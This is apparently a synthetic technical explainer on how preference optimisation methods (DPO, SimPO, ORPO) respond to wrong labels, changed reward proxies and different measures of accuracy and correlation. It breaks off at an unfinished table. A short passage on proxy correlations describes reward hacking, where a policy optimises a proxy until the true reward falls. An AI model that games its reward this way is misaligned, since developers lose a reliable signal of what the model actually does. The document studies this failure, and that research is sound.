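# How robust preference optimisation methods are to changes in the reward proxy or the preference data

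## Preference data, reward proxies and the three losses

Preference optimisation is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. By then, the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good example answers. Developers use comparisons because most people can tell which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) calls preference data a proxy signal because it stands in for values that no one has managed to specify.

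The older way of using preference comparisons is to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), simple preference optimisation (SimPO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) are newer methods that skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. A method is more robust the less the trained model changes when there is a change in the preference labels, the person or model that assigns them, or the responses being compared.

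### How a preference pair comes about

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, one marked chosen ($y_w$, for "winning") and the other rejected ($y_l$, for "losing"). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out a recipe in which the developer samples two responses from the fine-tuned model and a person picks the better one. Developers often collect more detail than this. Lambert describes early work at the AI company Anthropic in which people placed their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one response to strongly favouring the other. The developers then reduced each answer to a binary mark, so the training data did not distinguish a narrow preference from an overwhelming one.

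Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and most of the popular datasets for these methods now use a model as the labeller. For UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, an AI judge rated several responses to each prompt, and each pair consists of the top-rated response and a random lower-rated one. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) built some of its data by sampling five responses per prompt, scoring them with a ranking model called PairRM, and keeping the best and the worst. For mathematics problems, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checked each answer with a program, drew the chosen response at random from the correct ones and the rejected response from the incorrect ones, and skipped prompts where the answers were all correct or all incorrect. The pairs for Olmo 3, an open language model, were labelled by source,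 with a large model writing the chosen responses and a much smaller one writing the rejected responses.

A reward proxy is any scorer that stands in for the preferences one cares about, and each of these procedures can fail in its own way. AI judges such as GPT-4 are known to favour long answers and text that resembles their own. The size of the model that wrote a response is a fair guide to quality on average but a poor one for some prompts. The label "chosen" also means only that a response is better than the alternative. Lambert points out that both responses in a pair can be correct, or both incorrect, and that a model can still learn from the comparison.

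### From rewards to marks: the Bradley-Terry model

All three losses borrow their form from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that the labeller picks response $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2),$$

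where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give even odds. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference counts: adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities as they were.

Marks can favour the response with the lower reward even when nobody has made a mistake. If the model holds exactly and two responses differ in reward by 1, about 27 marks in 100 will be reversed in this way. The frequency of these reversals shows how close the two responses are in reward. Corruption adds further reversals at a rate unrelated to the true difference, and it is impossible to tell from a single mark whether a reversal came from corruption.

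One fits a reward model $r_\phi$ (with parameters $\phi$) to preference data by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. The loss is small when the chosen response $y_w$ scores well above the rejected response $y_l$.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same goal as the older two-step procedure. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy, meaning the language model in training, gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The goal is a policy that earns a high reward without straying far from the reference model:

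$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

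Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, the constant that makes the weights $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ add up to one. For each prompt the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

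minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is the reference model reweighted in favour of high-reward responses.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because the sum runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by reading the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

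$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can supply. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$ (with parameters $\theta$), in place of $\pi^*$ and dropping the cancelled term gives each response an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded marks then yields the DPO loss:

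$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The implicit reward measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. A chosen response can gain on the rejected response and still be less probable, so researchers separately track ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. The derivation describes an optimum, but as Lanchantin and colleagues note, it does not guarantee that a given fall in the loss raises the expected reward.

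### SimPO and ORPO

Meng and colleagues objected to the mismatch between DPO's implicit reward and the way a model produces text, since no reference model takes part when a user asks a question. SimPO uses the policy's average log-probability per token instead (a token is a word or piece of a word). With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

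In SimPO, $\beta$ now only scales the reward difference, and the target margin $\gamma > 0$ requires the chosen response to lead by a set amount. Meng and colleagues searched values of $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and of $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 1.6. The range for $\beta$ in DPO was 0.01 to 0.1, but $\beta$ plays a different role in that loss. The SimPO loss does not measure distance from the starting model, so they rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the policy from drifting.

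ORPO, from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, merges preference optimisation with supervised fine-tuning, so it needs neither a reference model nor a separate fine-tuning stage beforehand. Let $P_\theta(y\mid x) = \exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$, the typical probability per token, and let $\text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x) = P_\theta(y\mid x)/(1-P_\theta(y\mid x))$. The loss is

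$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The term before $\lambda$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. The log-odds term compares the chosen response with the rejected one, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Hong and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.25 for their larger models. They included the comparison because fine-tuning on chosen responses alone does not penalise rejected responses, which tend to resemble the chosen ones in subject and wording.

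### What each loss does with a wrong mark

Suppose the labeller has swapped the marks, so that $y_w$ is really the worse response. All three losses then push in the wrong direction, and the gradient (the direction and size of the training step) shows how hard. For DPO it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

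The factor in front lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the implicit reward disagrees more strongly with the preference label. Rafailov and colleagues included this weighting so that training concentrates on pairs the policy still orders incorrectly. But the factor is also large when the policy orders a pair correctly and the label is wrong. The better the policy has learned the true preference, the more strongly a pair with swapped labels pushes it away from that preference.

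SimPO has a similar weight, computed from average log-probabilities with $\gamma$ added inside the logistic function. ORPO's log-odds term has the weight $1/(1+\text{OR})$, where OR is the odds of the chosen response divided by those of the rejected one. In an invented example, two responses have 100 tokens each, with average log-probabilities of −0.7 for the better response and −0.9 for the worse. Later in training, these averages have moved to −0.6 and −1.0. The example uses a $\beta$ of 0.1 for DPO, and a $\beta$ of 2 and a $\gamma$ of 1 for SimPO.

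| Weight on the comparison | Start, correct mark | Start, swapped mark | Later, correct mark | Later, swapped mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| SimPO | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| ORPO, log-odds term | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The numbers are comparable only within a row, because the losses scale their steps differently. DPO gives the swapped and correct pairs equal weight at first, because the policy and the reference model are still identical, but by the later point it gives the swapped pair about seven times the weight of the correct one. SimPO and ORPO weight pairs using the policy's own probabilities, so a swapped pair that contradicts the starting model has the larger weight from the first step. SimPO's margin raises every weight, including those of the swapped pairs. Which method is more robust also depends on how many correct pairs counteract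 the swapped ones, how similar the two groups are, and how long training runs.

DPO sums the gradient over all the tokens in a response, so a mislabelled pair of long responses tends to move the model more than a mislabelled pair of short ones. SimPO divides by length. ORPO also has a fine-tuning term that trains the model to reproduce the response labelled chosen, regardless of the weight on the comparison term. If that response is the duller of two decent answers, this does little damage, but if it is false or harmful, the model is trained directly to write it. DPO and SimPO depend only on a difference between the two responses, so they can fit the same wrong label by making the better response less probable without making the worse one more probable. Several corrected losses, designed for data with a known or suspected share of wrong labels, change how DPO treats such pairs.

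### Offline and online training

Offline training uses a fixed set of preference pairs collected before training starts. Online training samples new responses from the current policy, has a labeller label them, and trains on the result. Both can use the same loss. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an online scheme by Guo and colleagues in which the policy produces two responses at each step and a second language model picks the better one. Human labellers would be too slow and expensive for this, so online training nearly always relies on a reward proxy.

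Other arrangements fall between these two. Lanchantin and colleagues define this range by $s$, the number of training steps between updates of the model that generates the responses. The responses always come from the latest policy when $s = 1$, while $s = \infty$ means that the generating model never changes and training is offline. They also tried 5, 10 and 100. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses an intermediate method that takes less compute. It generates one batch of responses from the model before training begins and mixes it with existing data. Responses from the model in training, or a recent version of it, are usually called "on-policy". Lambert notes that people in preference work use the term loosely, even for responses from a closely related model.

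In offline training, a labeller's errors remain a fixed share of a fixed dataset. In online training, they affect later data too, because they shape the policy that generates the next responses, which the same labeller then judges. If a reward proxy overrates long answers, the next round contains more long answers for it to overrate. Fresh responses also let the labeller penalise new faults that an old dataset never covered, but this helps only if the labeller can recognise them.

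### What the studies change

Some researchers keep the prompts and responses but swap the preference labels on a random share of the pairs, called the flip rate. This isolates the effect of wrong labels better than any other design, but random swaps imitate real errors poorly because real errors cluster. For example, a judge who prefers long answers will repeatedly err in favour of the longer response.

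Replacing the labeller produces clustered errors. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of online DPO, holds the prompts, the starting model and the training budget constant and varies the judge and the rule for selecting pairs. Such designs can change the training text as well as the labels. When a developer keeps the best and worst of five responses, a new labeller may pick a different pair. In online training, the responses themselves also diverge after the first update. Having both labellers label the same fixed pairs would isolate the effect of the labeller's judgement.

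Changing the responses, or how often each kind of comparison occurs, can alter the result even if every preference label is correct. For example, a dataset that always pairs strong answers with weak ones provides different information from a dataset of near-ties, even when the underlying preferences are the same. Studies that swap one public dataset for another usually change the prompts, responses and labeller together, which makes them realistic but makes it hard to tell which change affected the result.

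Users' preferences may also differ from those in the training data. Meng and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, which mainly concerns helpfulness, and acknowledge that their method does not explicitly consider safety or honesty. When the labels accurately record what the labellers preferred but a developer's users want something else, cleaning the data does not help, because there are no errors to remove.

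### Does the result change, or the order of the methods?

Researchers can measure how much one method's result changes when the data change, or whether the ranking of the methods changes. Suppose DPO, SimPO and ORPO each lose ten points of win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's output to a rival's) after a change of labeller. None of them is robust, but their ranking is the same, so a developer choosing between them would make the same choice. If two methods are only half a point apart, a change too small to matter for either can reverse their ranking.

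To find out whether a change in the data alters the ranking of methods, a study has to run several methods on both the original and the changed data, and tune each one properly on both. Meng and colleagues warn that careless tuning may have produced weak baselines in earlier comparisons. If a researcher tunes $\beta$ or $\gamma$ on clean data and keeps the values for corrupted data, a reversal in the ranking may reflect the settings rather than the loss. The methods also need adjusting to make them comparable even before the data change. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) gave ORPO a separate fine-tuning stage and a scale parameter $\beta$ so that it could compete with DPO on equal terms, and they treated SimPO as a relative of DPO whose reference model assigns every response the same probability. The judge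 that measures the outcome must also stay the same, because if it changes along with the labeller, a new ranking could come from either the models or the judge.

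## How ranking accuracy and agreement between proxies are measured

Measuring a win rate requires new responses from the trained model and a judge to compare them with another model's. Ranking accuracy takes less work to measure, because researchers only check whether the trained model orders the two responses in each existing preference pair as the labeller did. This check has several versions, and the same pair can pass one and fail another. Agreement between two reward proxies is similarly ambiguous, because researchers use "correlation" for several different calculations.

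### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, count a pair towards ranking accuracy when $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \ge \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, so a tie is also correct. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long responses tend to have lower probabilities than short ones. Chosen responses are usually the longer ones, and this alone pulls ranking accuracy down. The length-normalised form compares the average log-probability per token instead, and a pair is correct when

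$$\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x).$$

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward. For a separate reward model, this is the score it gives. For DPO, it is the implicit reward. Write $m$ for the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Let $h_\theta$ be the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected response's under the policy, and let $h_{\text{ref}}$ be the same difference under the reference model. The definition of the implicit reward then gives

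$$h_\theta = h_{\text{ref}} + \frac{m}{\beta}.$$

A pair counts towards reward accuracy when $m$ is positive, but towards ranking accuracy only when $m/\beta$ is large enough to make up for any lead the rejected response had in the reference model.

In an invented pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response has 116 tokens and a log-probability of −60 under the reference model, and the rejected response has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −50. After training, the log-probabilities are −58 and −55.

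| Quantity after training | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 | correct |
| Log-probability | −58 | −55 | −3 | incorrect |
| Average log-probability per token | −0.5 | −1.1 | 0.6 | correct |

Training moved both responses in the intended direction, and the DPO loss on this pair fell from 0.69 to 0.40. The rejected response's lead in log-probability shrank from 10 to 3, so the pair still counts as incorrect under plain ranking accuracy. The implicit reward margin would have to reach 1.0 to remove that lead. Under the length-normalised measure, the pair was already ranked correctly before training, with scores of about −0.52 for the preferred response and −1.0 for the rejected one. Neither form of ranking accuracy therefore changes for this pair after training.

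Chen and colleagues prefer the plain form because users receive responses sampled from $\pi_\theta$, and nobody has a clear way to sample from length-normalised probabilities. Meng and colleagues prefer the average because it is close to the quantity that guides generation, as in beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and ranks them as it goes. For ordinary sampling, the plain form is more relevant. The model in the example would write the rejected response about 20 times as often as the chosen one ($e^3 \approx 20$). However, with probabilities as small as $e^{-55}$, it would almost never write either, so all these measures concern texts that the model is unlikely to produce.

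SimPO's reward is the average log-probability multiplied by a constant, so its reward accuracy and its length-normalised ranking accuracy are the same number. The odds in ORPO also rise with the average log-probability, so ORPO orders responses in the same way. By contrast, Meng and colleagues found that the chosen response had the lower average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly. They also report higher reward accuracy for SimPO than for DPO on held-out pairs, but the two figures measure different things because SimPO's rewards include the starting model's ordering, which DPO's leave out. A comparison of how the two methods respond to a change in the data therefore needs the same formula for both.

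Ranking accuracy also depends on the number of responses per prompt. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a reward proxy is correct on a prompt only if it scores the preferred response above every one of $K$ rejected responses. Random scoring succeeds half the time with one rejected response and a quarter of the time with three. For UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues required the exact order of four responses, which random scoring gets right one time in 24. An accuracy of 40% would therefore be below chance on pairs but far above chance on the exact order of four responses.

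Errors in the test labels also lower measured accuracy. Suppose a model orders a share $a$ of the pairs correctly, and someone then swaps a random share $\varepsilon$ of the test labels. Its measured accuracy becomes $a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon$. With $a = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, measured accuracy falls from 80% to 68%, although the model has not changed. A study of corrupted training data therefore needs fixed test labels.

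### Forms of agreement between two proxies

Cross-proxy correlation has no standard definition. The simplest form is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs in which two proxies prefer the same response. It doesn't measure how strong those preferences are. When one of the two proxies is a human labeller, pairwise agreement is the same as reward accuracy.

Other forms use a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 for complete opposition to 1 for complete agreement. Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves and is highest when one proxy's scores are a straight-line function of the other's. Spearman correlation first replaces the scores with ranks. For $n$ responses without ties it equals

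$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of response $i$. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two proxies order alike minus the share that they order differently, again without ties. With 90% agreement it is therefore 0.8.

Researchers can calculate any of these within each prompt and average the results, or pool the responses to all prompts. Pooling is risky because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only reward differences. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that preference data therefore cannot determine a constant $C(x)$ added to every reward for a prompt. Two reward models can learn different constants for the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero, because the median or minimum of several models'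 scores would otherwise be meaningless.

Correlation pooled across prompts can misrepresent how well two proxies agree. In an invented example, proxy A scores two responses to an easy prompt 11 and 12, and two responses to a hard prompt 1 and 2. Proxy B scores the same responses 12 and 11, then 2 and 1. The proxies disagree on both pairs, so they would produce opposite preference labels throughout a dataset of these pairs. Yet their pooled Pearson correlation is 0.98, because both score the easy prompt's responses much higher. Two proxies can also agree on every pair but show little pooled correlation, if they add unrelated constants to each prompt's scores.

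A correlation also depends on which policy wrote the responses. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a proxy must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward on behaviour sampled from a base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same idea with a reference policy. (The method in these papers is also called ORPO, short for occupancy-regularized policy optimization, and has nothing to do with odds ratios.) In the notation of language models, with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of each reward over the reference model's responses, the correlation is

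$$r = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{r_{\text{proxy}}(x,y)-\mu_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}\cdot\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)-\mu_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\right].$$

Training moves the policy away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the formula does not guarantee the same correlation on the new responses. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt at intervals during reinforcement learning and measured the Spearman correlation between pairs of reward models. The average correlation fell as training went on, particularly when the penalty for leaving the starting model was weak. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) also compares correlations at randomly initialised and trained checkpoints. In some of its reinforcement learning environments, reward hacking (optimising the proxy until the true reward falls) occurred even though the proxy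 and the true reward were positively correlated. It did not occur with proxies that had a high correlation.

Researchers can also compare how two proxies rank whole models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 16,038 human votes on responses from 20 language models. The researchers ranked the 20 models with each reward model and calculated the Spearman and Kendall correlations with the ranking from the votes. They also compared tables of win rates between the models, using Pearson correlation row by row. One reward model, Athene-RM-70B, matched 67% of the individual votes but had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking. Another, Starling-RM-34B, matched 63% and had a correlation of 0.81. Averaging over hundreds of votes cancels many errors on individual responses, so a proxy can rank models well while often differing from human votes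 on single pairs. Offline training uses the individual pairs, and in a later experiment pairwise accuracy predicted human votes on the trained models much better than these rank correlations.

DPO, SimPO and ORPO can be ranked in six orders, so two judges with unrelated rankings would produce the same order by chance one time in six. A perfect rank correlation between two judges is therefore weak evidence when it comes from a single comparison of three methods.

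### The same correlation can give different training pairs

Suppose a proxy ranks five responses to a prompt in the order A, B, C, D, E. A second proxy swaps the top two and gives B, A, C, D, E, while a third swaps two in the middle and gives A, C, B, D, E. In each case two responses move by one place, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the Spearman correlation with the original order is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Each also agrees with the original order on nine of the ten pairs, so the Kendall correlation is 0.8.

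The effect on training depends on how the developer builds the pairs:

| Recipe for the training data | Original order | Top two swapped | Middle two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A over E | B over E | A over E |
| Best against second | A over B | B over A | A over C |
| All ten pairs | ten marks | one mark reversed | one mark reversed |

With the best-against-worst recipe, which Meng and colleagues used for some of their data, the middle swap does not affect training. The top swap changes the chosen response, but the new pair may still be correct if A and B are both better than E. With a best-against-second recipe, the top swap reverses the label. Frick and colleagues used a mixture of such recipes, taking the top response as chosen and a response of random rank as rejected. They kept the random ranks the same for every reward model, so any difference between two datasets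 came only from the scores.

Correlation becomes even less sensitive to the top of the list as the number of candidates grows. With sixteen responses, swapping the top two lowers the Spearman correlation only to 0.997. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and the models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out pairs from the original data. On summarisation, for instance, the 25 smallest models averaged 65.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different responses first out of sixteen more than half the time. When a study replaces the labeller, the share of training pairs that changed and the share whose marks reversed are more informative than a correlation alone.

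### Accuracy and correlation in one experiment

A correlation can also compare the strength of preferences across pairs. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, where each response has a numerical score. Across test pairs, they then correlated the difference in score between the two responses with the difference in DPO's implicit rewards. The constants $C(x)$ cancel within each pair, so they do not affect this correlation.

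DPO-PoP learns from comparisons between preferences. Each training item contains two preference pairs and a label marking the stronger preference. The loss pushes the implicit reward margin of the stronger pair above that of the weaker pair. In the iterative variant, every pair appears equally often as the stronger one. In the random variant, the researchers draw two pairs at random, so pairs with large score differences appear as the stronger one more often.

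| Method | Pearson | Spearman | Reward accuracy | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.294 | 0.300 | 71.2% | – |
| DPO with the dataset's margins | 0.343 | 0.345 | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 0.245 | 0.366 | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 0.364 | 0.369 | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The iterative variant has by far the best accuracy but the worst Pearson correlation. It gets more near-ties right but does worse on pairs with a large difference. Accuracy weights every pair equally, so correct near-ties can outweigh mistakes on pairs where the better response is obvious. The iterative variant's Spearman correlation is almost as high as the random variant's, so it ranks the strength of preferences fairly well but distorts their size. The random variant is no more accurate than plain DPO, yet it has the best correlations and the highest win rate. Its lead in win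 rate over the iterative variant is larger than the intervals from six random seeds (about one point either side), but its lead over DPO with the dataset's margins is not.

Neither ranking accuracy nor correlation can replace looking at what the model writes. In a smaller experiment by Chittepu and colleagues, correlation was no better a guide than accuracy. They trained on 5,000 pairs and had an AI judge compare the preferences for DPO-PoP. A version of DPO that weights each pair by its score difference had the best accuracy and was best on both correlations, but its win rate against plain DPO was 50.7% (±1.8). The random variant of DPO-PoP came second on accuracy and both correlations, and won 62.2% of the time.

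### Win rate and regret

A model's win rate depends on the judge, the prompts and the model it is compared against. Eisenstein and colleagues measured it as the share of prompts on which a large reward model scored the trained model's response above the starting model's. They also had a language model judge the same comparisons. Because such judges can favour whichever response they see first, the researchers showed it the responses in both orders and took a majority vote over eight answers for each order. A win rate of 50% against the starting model means no improvement, but on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which models are compared with GPT-4 Turbo, a score well below 50% can still be a large gain for a small model.

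These choices can change the ranking of methods even when the trained models stay the same. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and with ORPO, then tested both models on several benchmarks. Each won 24.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, but DPO led by 26.8% to 24.5% after a correction for response length. ORPO led by 20.8% to 16.3% on Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder questions and no length correction. Chance may explain part of this reversal, since the 95% interval for a win rate near 20% on 500 questions is roughly ±3.5 points if each question is treated as an independent trial.

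Ranking accuracy does not settle such disagreements. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate both rise early in DPO training, but later accuracy keeps rising while the win rate falls. In SimPO, Meng and colleagues found that increasing the target margin $\gamma$ kept raising reward accuracy, while the win rate rose and then fell.

Regret measures what the developer loses by using a proxy. It needs a reference reward, the scorer that a simulation treats as the truth. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reference reward of a policy's responses. If $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ is the policy trained on the proxy and $\pi_{\text{direct}}$ is the one trained on the reference reward itself, then

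$$\text{regret} = J(\pi_{\text{direct}}) - J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}).$$

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compares the two policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model, so that neither gains an advantage by moving further. The experiment treats each reward model in a collection in turn as the truth and uses the others as proxies. This gives many pairs of proxy error and regret, which show how well a measure of error predicts regret.

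Shang and colleagues use a related measure, regret, to assess the choice between reward models. If training with the best available reward model raises the reference reward by $R_{\text{best}}$ and training with the selected one raises it by $R_{\text{chosen}}$, the regret is $100(R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{chosen}})/R_{\text{best}}$. Gains of 0.20 and 0.15 give a regret of 25%. They trained each of four language models with thirteen reward models, running each combination three times, and selected the reward model with the highest accuracy. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the actual gain stayed below 0.4.

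Their explanation is that some ranking errors do no harm. If a proxy puts two responses in the wrong order but scores both below the policy's current average, reinforcement learning will generally make both less likely. They tested a version of accuracy that ignores an error when every rejected response scores below that average. This version usually predicted the gain better, though still weakly. The argument may not apply to DPO, which has no such average in its loss.

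### How to state robustness

A claim about robustness should name an outcome, a change in the input and the size of both. Let $M_0$ be the outcome with the original data and $M_d$ the outcome after a change of size $d$. A simple measure of sensitivity is

$$S = \frac{M_0 - M_d}{d}.$$

For corrupted labels, $d$ can be the increase in the flip rate, and for a new labeller it can be the share of training pairs that changed. If a method's win rate against the starting model falls from 60% to 54% when the flip rate rises from 0 to 20%, $S$ is 0.3 points of win rate per point of flip rate. A single slope would not show a sudden collapse, so researchers should measure the win rate at several values of $d$ and show the whole curve.

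A low slope is desirable only if the method also improves on the starting model, since a method that leaves that model unchanged has a slope of zero. Suppose a rival method goes from 54% to 52% over the same range. Its slope is a third as large, but the first method produces the better model at both ends of the range. Reporting the share of the original gain that remains is helpful, and here that share is 40% for the first method and 50% for the rival.

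Random variation between training runs limits what such comparisons can show. Suppose that win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that researchers train five models on the original data and five on the corrupted data for each method. If one method's win rate falls by 6 points, the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.2 points, so random variation is unlikely to explain the fall. If another method's win rate falls by 4 points, the two methods differ by 2 points, with an interval of about ±2.8, so the researchers cannot say which is more robust. They would need about ten seeds per condition to distinguish a 2-point difference from random variation.

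Only some published intervals include variation between training runs. Chittepu and colleagues calculated theirs from repeated training. Frick and colleagues trained one model per reward model and collected about 2,000 human comparisons for each, so their 95% intervals reflect the choice of voters and prompts but not variation between training runs.

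## Theory: how the trained model depends on the distribution of comparisons

The model that DPO trains can depend on how often each pair of responses appears in the dataset, even if the labeller is accurate and the supply of pairs is unlimited.

If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with one true reward, and the policy can give any response any probability, then one set of implicit rewards matches every preference probability. This set is the best fit for each pair separately, so the number of comparisons per pair does not affect it, provided that the comparisons link all the responses. The derivation of DPO assumes this kind of unrestricted policy, as do idealised formulas for ranking accuracy. In a real language model, all responses share the same parameters, so making one response more probable also changes the probabilities of others. If no parameter setting matches every preference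 probability, the trained model fits some pairs imperfectly, and the pairs that appear most often have the most influence on the result.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what this compromise is. For one prompt, let $p_{ij}$ be the true probability that the labeller prefers response $i$ to response $j$, let $\hat p_{ij}(\theta)$ be the probability implied by the policy's implicit rewards, and let $n_{ij}$ be the number of comparisons between the two. With unlimited data, minimising the DPO loss is the same as solving

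$$\min_\theta \sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\hat p_{ij}(\theta)\big),$$

where $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities. If the policy can express the true reward, every term falls to zero and the counts drop out. Otherwise they set the weight of each error. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data.

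Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. Raising $\theta$ makes A more probable and B less probable, so A and B cannot both be more probable than C.

The true reward of A exceeds that of C by 1, and the policy can express this only with a positive $\theta$. B is better than both A and C, which calls for a negative $\theta$. The outcome therefore depends on which comparisons are most common:

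| Method and number of comparisons | A (reward 1) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 0) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
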